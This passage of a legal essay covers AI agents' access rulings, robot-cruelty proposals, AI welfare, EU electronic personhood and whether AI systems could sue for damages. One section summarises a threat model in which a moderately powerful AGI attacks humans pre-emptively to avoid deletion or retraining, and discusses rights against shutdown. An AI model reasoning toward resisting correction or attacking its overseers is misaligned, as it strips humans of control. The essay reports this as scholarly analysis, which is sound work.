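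Amazon replies that the customer's permission isn't the only one that matters. It says that Comet is vulnerable to criminals who could steal customers' data, and that companies that shop on other people's behalf should do so openly. A spokesperson compared these companies to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that advertises a restaurant's menu as its own service better than it fits a customer who uses her own account and has help with the clicking.

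Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A company can sue if this costs it at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon said it had spent more than that detecting and blocking Comet.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a service that gathered people's social media contacts in one place, and users had willingly shared their passwords with it. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still shut Power out, and that Power's continued access was unlawful once it ignored Facebook's cease-and-desist letter (Jones Day, 2026). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney used similar reasoning to temporarily bar Perplexity from customers' Amazon accounts, finding that it probably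 had the users' permission but not Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit reversed her on 4 August. Writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, because Comet runs on the customer's own machine and that machine requests the pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but on the evidence before the court those servers never contacted Amazon's. Smith also reasoned that the Assistant itself couldn't be accessing Amazon's computers, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

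Power Ventures was of limited help to Amazon because the court in that case assumed that access had occurred and considered only whether it was permitted. Smith also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, courts read it in the defendant's favour.

Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The company feared that the Assistant might choose a worse price or delivery option and so spoil the shopping experience. He considered this harm rather abstract and thought it unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it.

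McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called Chesney's decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents. That seems harsh, since Chesney had described the question as close and the existing cases didn't fit it well. Smith limited his ruling to the facts before him. Perplexity could still be liable if it controlled the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers, and he left open whether tort law might make Perplexity responsible for what the Assistant does.

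The ruling also leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, and notifying customers that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. It also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, and that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its servers work.

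Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge has since dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the device could matter, because it is much harder to say that only the customer accesses Amazon if Perplexity's own servers load Amazon's pages for iPhone users. No final judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

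These rulings apply hacking laws, which concern who entered a computer and whether they had permission, not discrimination. Preferring to shop through an agent is also not a protected characteristic. A customer who can't use a keyboard or see the screen might have a separate claim that Amazon should modify its ban for her. But in the western states, the Ninth Circuit holds that Title III covers a website only if it is connected to a physical place. A deaf subscriber lost a case against Netflix in 2015 for that reason. The Amazon customer would also have to show that she needs the agent, which is difficult if the site works well with her screen reader.

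### What the user has to prove

*Fortyune v. American Multi-Cinema* (2004) sets out what a customer must show under Title III. Robert Fortyune, who was quadriplegic, needed his wife to sit beside him at the cinema to help him. Another couple had taken the companion seat, and the manager wouldn't make them move. The Ninth Circuit required Fortyune to prove that he was disabled, that the company ran a public accommodation, and that it had refused his request for a reasonable modification that his disability made necessary. He won an order making the cinema change its policy.

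The owner of a guide robot would have to prove the same things. The second is usually easy to prove. The dispute will mostly be about whether she needs the robot and whether letting it in is reasonable. The business then has to prove any defence. She doesn't have to show that the manager dislikes disabled people. A rule against all robots can be unlawful even if he adopted it before he met her.

Fortyune's wife was a legal person, but the claim for the seat was his because he needed her there. A robot, like a guide dog, has no claim to enter a restaurant without its handler. The woman's claim would be unchanged if she replaced her robot with another model that guided her equally well, but the restaurant could turn the robot away if she lent it to a sighted friend.

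Perplexity's defence also depends on the Assistant having no independent status. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's. If the Assistant were a legal person, it would need its own permission to access Amazon's computers, and the customer's password might no longer be enough.

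## hitchBOT and the proposal to outlaw cruelty to robots

The law can protect something without letting it sue. Justice the horse lost his civil case in Oregon, but his former owner pleaded guilty to neglecting him. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, has explored whether the law should protect some robots in a similar way, by outlawing cruelty to them. The destruction of a robot called hitchBOT in 2015 is a useful test of the idea, because it upset many people and nobody faced charges.

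### A hitchhiker made from a bucket

Two Canadian professors, David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller, created hitchBOT in 2013 to study how people treat a robot that needs their help. It had a plastic bucket for a body and a screen that showed eyes and a mouth. It could hold a simple conversation but couldn't walk, so it travelled only when strangers picked it up. In the summer of 2014, strangers took it across Canada, from Halifax to Victoria, in less than four weeks. It later toured Germany and the Netherlands.

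On 17 July 2015 hitchBOT left Boston for San Francisco. Two weeks later, in Philadelphia, someone stripped it, tore off its limbs and took its head, which has never been found. Its camera took only occasional photographs and did not capture the attacker. In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery recalls an "outpouring of unmistakably moral sentiment" on social media.

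The makers said they had no interest in finding the vandals or pressing charges. They rebuilt the robot, which now stands in a museum in Paderborn, Germany. In 2019 they made a successor, hitchBOT 2.0, which appeared in the French play *Killing Robots*.

If the makers had found the attacker, they could have sued for conversion, but a bucket and some electronics are not worth much. The criminal penalty would probably have been small too. In Pennsylvania, the seriousness of criminal mischief depends mainly on the owner's loss. Damage of $500 or less is usually a summary offence, the lowest category, and a felony generally requires a loss above $5,000. The feelings of everyone who had followed hitchBOT's journey don't count towards the owner's loss. However, torturing a dog in Pennsylvania can now be a felony even if the dog cost its owner nothing.

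### Darling's argument

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robots, like that for animals. In *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, Selinger calls this "a radical idea". But Darling presented her analysis as descriptive, a basis for debating what the law should be.

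Her argument starts from how people respond to lifelike machines as if they were alive, even when they know they aren't. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) cites a test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. The robot lost a leg with each explosion and kept crawling on the rest. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought people owe no duties to animals themselves. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it's too old to work, arguing that someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Darling suggests the same could be true of cruelty to robots that look and act alive.

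The law protects animals partly for people's sake. Californians voted in 1998 to ban the slaughter of horses for human food, while cattle slaughter remained legal. Cows feel pain too, so the difference has more to do with people's fondness for horses than with the animals' pain. In a passage quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013), Darling argues that a society that protects animals because of such attachments may want to protect social robots as well.

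Flattery, a philosopher, points out that Kant's argument is about what cruelty does to the person who commits it, so it isn't defeated by the fact that animals suffer and robots, as far as anyone knows, don't. A better objection, which he attributes to Paula Sweeney, is that people who kick a robot, unlike people who kick a dog, believe it doesn't feel pain, so they might learn nothing that carries over to dogs or humans. Flattery answers that people's moral reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what they believe about it.

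### What would the crime be?

According to Mulligan, Darling defines a social robot as a physical machine that acts autonomously and interacts with people socially. hitchBOT probably fits, since it chatted with the people who gave it lifts, although it couldn't go anywhere by itself. A delivery robot is a harder case, because it deals with most pedestrians only to get past them. A driverless taxi probably falls outside the definition, and so does an AI agent that exists only online.

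*Silicon Rights* (2012) quotes Darling acknowledging that a law would also have to define "mistreatment" and "death". If an owner copies a smashed robot's memory into a new body, for instance, it is unclear whether the robot has died.

An offence modelled on animal cruelty might cover anyone who intentionally torments or destroys a social robot without a good reason. It would need exceptions for repair, recycling and testing. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee kicked Spot, its four-legged robot, which staggered and regained its balance. A sensible law would allow the kick because it had a purpose, even though it made many viewers uncomfortable or angry. Researchers who study robot abuse, including Darling, would also need an exception.

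The offence would also apply to the robot's owner. Vandalism law lets people smash their own property, but Flattery argues that a ban based on Kant's reasoning should stop them, because hitting a robot would harden its owner as much as it would harden a stranger. The owner also couldn't waive the protection by letting someone else hit the robot. The robot would still have no rights of its own, just as Oregon's neglect law gave the horse Justice none.

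Applying the ban to owners would make it harder to enforce, since most of the relevant acts would happen at home. Police would have to investigate a man for beating his own toy dinosaur, for example. Flattery mentions a narrower proposal by Kamil Mamak to ban only public violence against robots, because of the distress it causes. That version would have covered the attack on hitchBOT if it happened in public. But it gives up most of Kant's reasoning, because a person who becomes callous through private cruelty is no less dangerous to others.

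### Do people hesitate to hurt robots?

In 2013 Darling ran a workshop in Geneva with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs that whimper and squirm. After groups had played with the robots for about 45 minutes, she told them to hurt and destroy the Pleos. Flattery reports that every participant refused. Robohub says participants eventually destroyed one Pleo, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* describes a reluctant man who struck it with a hatchet while the others looked on. Darling has explained that this happened only after she threatened to destroy all the robots unless someone sacrificed one.

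The workshop had no comparison group. Some participants may have felt sorry for the Pleos, but others may have disliked breaking an expensive toy in front of strangers.

*Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), by Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, reports a controlled experiment in which participants watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that moves like an insect, and then had to hit it with a mallet. Some first read a short story that gave the toy a name and a personality. People who scored high on a questionnaire about concern for others hesitated longer before striking, and this link was stronger when the toy had a story. The experiment measured a delay of seconds, which is much weaker evidence than a refusal would be.

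In 2018, Horstmann and colleagues asked 89 people to switch off a small humanoid robot after talking to it. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Of those, 13 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no plea. But people often follow instructions to mistreat a robot even when they feel sympathy for it. In *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (2008), Bartneck and Hu asked people to give a robot what looked like increasingly strong electric shocks. The robot begged them to stop, and many seemed concerned, but every participant went on to the maximum of 450 volts.

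Physical measurements suggest that people are sincere when they say robot abuse upsets them. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of someone either playing with a Pleo or torturing it (*An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, 2013). The torture video caused more physical arousal and more negative feelings. Playing with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that attachment drives the reaction.

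The same team scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched someone treat a woman, a Pleo and a box either kindly or violently. Kind treatment of the woman and the robot produced similar activity in regions involved in emotion. When the treatment was violent, the scans suggested more concern for the woman than for the robot. The sample is too small to give a good estimate of that difference, and brain activity doesn't show how someone will act.

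In *Why Do Children Persistently Abuse Robots?* (2016), Nomura and colleagues observed a humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping centre for 13 days. Children blocked its path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers interviewed 23 of these children, aged five to nine. Most thought of the robot as humanlike rather than as a machine, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. Many said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed the abuse.

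In October 2026, The Business Times reported on a survey by Lindsay Ouellette, a psychology professor in Philadelphia. She asked college students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot, and one in five said they would consider aggression for $100. The article gives no sample size. The answers are hypothetical, and students who said no may have been thinking about the police rather than the robot's feelings.

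Together, these studies support the first step of Darling's argument fairly well. Many people react to a robot's apparent suffering even though they know it is a machine. But most of the experiments were small, and they measured what participants felt or did within minutes, not how they behaved after they went home.

### Does the cruelty spread?

No study found so far shows that abusing robots leads to violence against people or animals. Flattery, who defends the argument, says he knows of none linking bad treatment of robots to bad treatment of humans. It would also be hard to get an ethics committee to approve an experiment that tried to make people more violent.

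The best indirect evidence is about animal cruelty. Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared 153 people prosecuted for abusing animals in Massachusetts with 153 of their neighbours. The abusers were about five times as likely to have committed a violent crime. But their animal abuse was no more likely to come before their violence than after it, which suggests that a lack of empathy, or some other trait, caused both. Flattery replies that repeated cruelty could still make the underlying trait worse, which is plausible, but he doesn't have data showing it.

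Critics often compare robot abuse with violent video games, which millions of people play without attacking anyone. The American Psychological Association has concluded that such games are associated with more aggression and less empathy, but not that they cause real-world violence. But Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour in a study of 1,004 British teenagers. Flattery argues that a robot's physical body makes hitting it more like hitting an animal than hitting a character on a screen. That's a reason to study robots separately, but it doesn't show that abusing them has worse effects than playing violent games.

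Darling has also asked whether mistreating a robot might be a warning sign of an abusive personality. If it is, a teacher who sees a child torturing a Pleo may have good reason to talk to the parents. A ban could make the sign harder to notice, since people would hide the mistreatment.

In *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, Zuckerman (2013) reports an audience member's objection that Darling's claim was really about character, whereas the law generally punishes acts for their consequences. When a woman once told Darling that she wouldn't mind torturing a robot and asked if that made her a bad person, Darling said yes. Even if Darling was right, being a bad person is not a crime. Flattery accepts the related difficulty that if the state could ban anything that makes people more likely to mistreat others, it might have to ban alcohol first, because the evidence against alcohol is much stronger.

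### Mulligan's case for revenge

Mulligan, a law professor, uses Darling's reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. If the law should treat robots in whatever way is psychologically best for humans, it should sometimes let people hurt them. She argues that money alone often leaves victims dissatisfied, because they also want the wrongdoer to face consequences. Victims may direct their anger at the robot, and not always irrationally. Suppose a gardening robot learns from unusual experiences to break windows, and not even its programmers can explain why. Mulligan thinks the robot itself is then the best answer to what caused the damage.

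She wants this done through a formal process rather than by a mob. For example, an official might declare that the robot caused the harm before the victim takes a hammer to it. The woman in Arizona who alleges that a delivery robot struck her repeatedly could perhaps ask for this as well as damages. The proposal wouldn't excuse whoever attacked hitchBOT, which had not hurt anyone, or the three men in Sacramento, who seem to have been angry about AI in general.

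The psychological evidence is also uncertain. Mulligan cites research suggesting that revenge satisfies people when the offender understands why it is happening, which a delivery robot can't do. She hopes that public recognition of the wrong can make up for this. She also cites a study which found that punishing someone can prolong the victim's anger, and she worries about punishing innocent owners. The simplest solution is to let the owner decide whether the victim may destroy the robot. A company could hand over the robot as part of an injury settlement, and this would require no new law unless the legislature had already passed a ban on cruelty that binds owners.

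Mulligan and Darling therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would base the law on evidence about how attacking a robot affects people, but neither has enough of that evidence.

### Eyes, names and company property

A cruelty law could reward companies for making their machines look vulnerable. Serve gives its delivery robots human names and bright round eyes, and its chief executive told the New York Times that vandalism was "very top of mind" in the design. According to Jacobs, the eyes blink and the robots turn slightly to signal where they are going. If the law protected only robots that seem alive, an operator could increase the criminal penalties for attacking its fleet by adding a face to each machine.

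Sympathy can also lead people to put a machine's safety before their own. Mulligan notes that Darling has described soldiers who made military decisions to keep their robots from harm. A pedestrian who steps into traffic to save a delivery robot with a sad face would be making a similar mistake, and the robot's company would benefit.

A group of British experts convened by two research councils addressed part of this problem in 2010. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics* says that designers shouldn't use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. The group's example was a toy whose maker claims it has needs that the family must then pay for. The group accepted that owners may want to protect robots from vandals, but rejected arming robots for self-defence. Blinking eyes are far milder than a taser, and a passer-by who feels a little sorry for a robot hasn't lost anything. The principle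 would matter more if a robot showed distress when a customer tried to cancel its subscription.

Flattery also argues that supporters of protection should want fewer lifelike robots. If abusing them makes people dangerous, the safest course is not to build them unless there is a good reason, such as health care. A legislature could also limit the offence to companion robots, which would remove most of the incentive to put faces on delivery robots.

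### Is vandalism law enough?

Attacking a robot in public is mostly illegal already. The person who destroyed hitchBOT in Philadelphia almost certainly committed a crime, and prosecutors have used vandalism law against people accused of attacking Waymo's cars. But police had no suspect in the hitchBOT case, and the robot's makers said they weren't interested in a prosecution. A cruelty law wouldn't have identified a suspect, though it might have given police a reason to keep looking despite the makers' lack of interest.

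The new offence would change the law in two ways. It would apply to owners, and the penalty could depend on how the attacker behaved instead of what the robot cost. Legislators could achieve the second change by letting judges consider a robot's importance to the public when sentencing vandals, much as some laws punish damage to monuments more heavily. The case for including owners depends almost entirely on the claim that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people. Until there is evidence for this, a ban on hitting one's own robot seems hard to justify.

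### If an AI system could suffer

Darling's argument works even if no robot ever feels anything. A separate argument is that some AI systems might suffer, in which case people should protect them for the systems' own sake. As Flattery sets it out, a being that can feel pleasure or pain matters morally, and people have a reason to pass laws protecting beings that matter. So if an AI system can feel pain, people have a reason to protect it, whether or not abusing it makes anyone crueller.

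It is difficult to find out whether an AI system feels anything. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, such as whether a system has a model of its own attention. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Their method assumes that consciousness depends on the kind of computation a system performs. If consciousness requires a living body, a system could meet all 14 indicators without feeling anything.

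*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future, either because they are conscious or because they can set and pursue their own goals in a sophisticated enough way to have interests. The paper doesn't claim that any system already meets either condition. It recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

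In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, after tests in which a model showed what the company called apparent distress. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. The measure has little downside, so it is easier to defend under that uncertainty than a criminal law would be.

Apparent distress is weak evidence of suffering, however, because a language model may only be imitating human writing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch raises this problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that work on AI welfare was premature and dangerous, and that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. His advice resembles Flattery's about lifelike robots. But if a system could suffer, training it not to show signs of suffering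 would only make the suffering harder to detect.

Darling's argument supports protecting a Pleo, which whimpers convincingly but runs on simple software, while the argument from suffering might support protecting a language model in a data centre that has no face or body. Even if such a model controlled a robot, breaking the robot's wheel might cause the model no pain, though some forms of training might. A law based on suffering would therefore apply mainly to developers, who decide how to train a system and how many copies to run. It could require them to test for signs of suffering and to submit risky experiments to an outside committee, as many laboratories already must for research on animals. A passer-by who kicks a robot has no way to run such tests first, so the criminal law would be a poor place to start.

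## The proposal to let AI systems sue and keep damages

The most developed case for letting AI systems sue doesn't depend on their having feelings. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that future AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and claim in tort, because this would make them less likely to attack people. Peter Salib is a law professor and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher. They point out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that companies and nation-states already have these rights. (Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would first have to change their laws denying AI personhood.)

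Their argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long, complex plans. They assume that such a system has goals that conflict with people's and can predict how people will respond to it. They also assume that it is moderately powerful, meaning it has some chance of escaping human control but could lose a fight. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, didn't qualify because its owner could switch it off. A system that could easily defeat humanity doesn't qualify either, since legal rights would give it little reason to hold back.

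### Why an AI system might strike first

A company can now delete or retrain its AI systems whenever it likes. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this to an AGI with the wrong goals, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter it, because a court could hardly do anything worse than what its owner already plans to do.

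They model the situation as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. The payoffs are invented numbers that measure how far each side gets what it wants.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

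If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

Salib and Goldstein think a ban on deleting AI systems would be too fragile a remedy if companies could still put the systems to work. AIs would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone. A total of 5,000 could be split into 1,500 for AIs and 3,500 for humans, but no division of 3,999 would satisfy both sides. Humans would also give something up under the ban, so AIs might expect them to repeal it.

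### How trade is meant to change the outcome

Trade can make both sides better off. An AI system might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side performs first risks being cheated, so the trade doesn't happen. If a court will make a side that cheats pay damages, both sides do better by keeping the bargain, and each gains 3 in the model.

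That is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, but an attack ends all trade. If the two sides keep trading instead, each has 5,001 after 1,667 trades. This is how contract rights are supposed to make peace more profitable than war.

Granting AIs rights wouldn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but they hope the rights would show AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

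The calculation also assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. They say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading stops forever. Each side would then make 1,000 trades on average, worth 3,000 in total, so attacking would be worth more. The chance would have to be below 0.06% for trading to be worth more than attacking. That threshold would be higher if each trade were worth more, and the model's figure of 3 per trade is as arbitrary as its other numbers.

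AIs must also continue to have a reason to trade with people. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that they might. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system that is better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its servers, so it can use its scarce computer chips for more valuable work. The argument fails if the system is short of energy, which people need too. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

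The proposal's evidence that trade prevents violence comes from people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent the First World War. People also have reasons besides profit not to kill each other, and an AI system might not share them.

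### Which rights, and against whom?

The right to sue in tort is meant to protect trade. If people could destroy an AI system or its property without paying damages, they could force it to work by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider claims for intentional harm essential. They think claims for carelessness might be unnecessary if AI systems are very good at avoiding accidents. They leave open whether a system without emotions could claim for emotional distress.

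The proposal would not give AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities, or keep their activities broadly private, because these could make them more dangerous or harder to monitor. It leaves open whether they should have political rights such as voting. It would also impose duties on AI systems, such as disclosing information to regulators, with heavy penalties for violations that could work once a system had money to lose.

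The main danger is that an AI system would use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would have attacked anyway, so at worst the rights delay the attack. This is reassuring only if they are right that such a system would attack by default. If companies could have kept it under control without giving it rights, the rights would have created the danger.

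Salib and Goldstein's argument gives little reason to let a delivery robot sue a man who kicks it. The robot makes no long-term plans, and the man isn't trying to disable AI systems permanently. Even for an AGI, the greatest threat in their model comes from its owner, so a right to sue would matter most against a company that deleted it or took its earnings. They would rather grant rights too early than too late, as a sign of good faith, so some weaker systems might get them too.

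### Europe's electronic persons

The best-known official proposal for AI personhood was meant to compensate people harmed by robots. In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members worried that victims might not be able to tell who was responsible when a robot made its own decisions.

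This was the last of six options, which included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and members suggested it only for the long run. They wrote that for the time being responsibility had to lie with a human, and they did not propose letting robots sue.

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter against the idea, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). The letter called electronic personality "nonsensical" and blamed science fiction for distorting the Parliament's view of robots. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed it, while UP' Magazine counted 220 signatories.

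Their main practical objection was that the new status would let manufacturers escape responsibility, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018). The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* also describes the proposal as moving responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. But another option in the resolution would have protected manufacturers more directly, by limiting their liability if they paid into a compensation fund, without making any robot a person.

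Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* explains that the signatories also thought no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Treating robots like human beings might give them human rights, and treating them like companies would require human beings to represent and direct them.

The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In 2019 a group of experts it had appointed concluded that this was unnecessary, because the law could hold existing people or organizations responsible for harm caused by AI. The Parliament took the same view in a resolution of October 2020. The Commission then proposed making it easier for victims to sue companies over AI, but abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU did revise its product liability rules, which now expressly treat software as a product. The new rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

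### Standing without feelings

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving rights to forests and rivers, even though they feel nothing. For a thing to hold rights in a meaningful sense, he argued, a guardian must be able to sue on its behalf, the court must consider the injury to the thing itself, and any remedy must benefit it. If a river were polluted, for example, the polluter might pay to clean the water, and the guardian would keep the money in a trust fund.

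The proposal would give an AI system more than the right to appear as a plaintiff. If its owner received the damages, the system would not meet Stone's third condition, that the relief must benefit the plaintiff itself. But it is harder to say what benefits a delivery robot than what benefits a river. Salib and Goldstein look at an AI system's goals, which they think people can infer from its behaviour without first settling whether it is conscious. That approach suits an AGI that uses its money to pursue a project. It suits the delivery robot less well, because the robot's only apparent goal is to deliver dinner, and its owner chose that goal.

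A legislature would also have to decide what kind of legal personhood to give AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares the fictional personhood that companies have with "legal identity", which is non-fictional. AI systems would need only fictional personhood to claim damages, since companies can already sue although no one thinks they feel pain.

### What would the smashed robot recover?

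If a man in Los Angeles stamps on the delivery robot from the earlier example, the company that owns it would recover $7,834 by that estimate, including $7,500 for the machine. If the robot had spent 30 days learning a new district and nobody had saved what it learned, under present law the company could also claim the cost of teaching it again. At $20 a day, those 30 days would add $600, for a total of $8,434.

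Suppose a new law lets the robot sue as well, and it claims $8,204 for the machine, two weeks' income and what it had learned. The man would then owe $16,638 for an attack that caused $8,434 in losses. The robot's whole claim is double recovery, because the company has already claimed for the same things.

To avoid this, a court would have to determine who owned what. The company owns the machine, so the robot can't claim the machine's value. The robot has a loss of its own only if the law has given it rights of its own, for example if the new law lets it keep 10% of its income and own what it has learned.

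| Loss | Company, present law | Company, new law | Robot, new law | Robot, with a nightly backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | $7,500 | $7,500 | $0 | $0 |
| Two weeks' income | $104 | $94 | $10 | $10 |
| Collecting the wreck | $200 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| The customer's dinner | $30 | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| What the robot had learned | $600 | $0 | $600 | $20 |
| Total | $8,434 | $7,824 | $610 | $30 |

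*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the computing resources it needs to exist. Under that rule, the man would still owe $8,434 if there is no backup, but $610 of it would go to the robot. If the law also let the robot own its body, the robot could claim the $7,500 too, and the total would stay the same. Pain would be an additional loss that the company couldn't claim, but nobody can yet show that a robot feels any.

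The nightly backup reduces the robot's claim to $30, because only a day's learning is gone. Loading the backup into a spare robot that evening would also remove the $10 of lost income. But a court would have to decide whether the restored system is the same plaintiff. If so, it has lost almost nothing, and if not, the original plaintiff no longer exists and can't use the damages. Wrongful death laws mainly compensate the family of the person killed, which a robot doesn't have.

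Somebody would also have to hold the $610. A guardian who charged $150 an hour would use it up in about four hours. If the robot controlled the money, the obvious purchase would be another 30 days of training, probably from the company that owns it. The $600 would then go to the company, as it does under present law. An AGI could instead rent computing time for a project of its own, which is the kind of spending Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

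### Who would control the claim?

The company could train the robot to drop its claim or hand over whatever it won. It could also require each new robot to sign away all future damages before its first delivery, and a robot with no money and nowhere else to go could hardly refuse.

A legislature could ban such agreements and appoint an independent guardian. But the company could still delete the robot, or retrain it until it wanted something else. *Against Coercion* would prevent this by making an AI system's property rights inalienable. The company would then no longer own the robot in any ordinary sense, and might not think it worth building.

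Rights against deletion also worry people who want to be able to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances people's conflicting rights and could allow a shutdown subject to fair procedures. This is reasonable as long as the hearing can come after the shutdown. Police can arrest a dangerous suspect before a judge considers the case, and people would need a similar power over an AI system that was attacking a hospital's computers.

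### Would companies hide behind their robots?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the objection about manufacturers in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They argued that people could use artificial persons to escape their own liability, and that it might be impossible to hold a robot to account for violating someone's rights. Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies raises the same problem, since such a company might be unable to pay its victims.

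A similar case involved the International Tin Council, an organization of governments that bought and sold tin to stabilize its price. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held that the member states didn't have to pay the council's debts, because it was a separate legal person.

Salib and Goldstein would reply that an AI system with property can pay damages and has a reason to avoid them. That works for a rich AGI but not for a robot with $610, unless the robot is insured.

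The objection is much stronger against electronic personality, which was about who pays for harm a robot causes, than against letting a robot sue. A legislature could let the robot claim damages and still make its owner liable for everything it does. A company that owns robots might then try to hide money from its creditors in the robots' accounts. Courts can already undo transfers meant to cheat creditors, but they would have to watch for this kind.

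### Counting the copies

Suppose the company loads the smashed robot's backup into 50 machines. All 50 have the same memories and an equally good claim to be the plaintiff. Compensatory damages limit the problem, because the attack destroyed only the $20 of learning since the last backup, and that total stays the same however many copies sue. A statute that awarded every plaintiff a minimum sum would be much easier to exploit by making copies.

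Salib and Goldstein treat identical copies that can coordinate as one decision-maker. A court could follow this and let the 50 share one claim and one account. But copies that work in different districts will learn different things, and they may eventually disagree about how to spend the money. Salib and Goldstein suggest denying AI systems the right to copy themselves, but that doesn't stop a company from copying them. The European Parliament wanted each robot to have a registration number linking it to its compensation fund. A similar register could record which copy may sue, if officials update it whenever someone makes a new copy.

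### What it would cost the people sued

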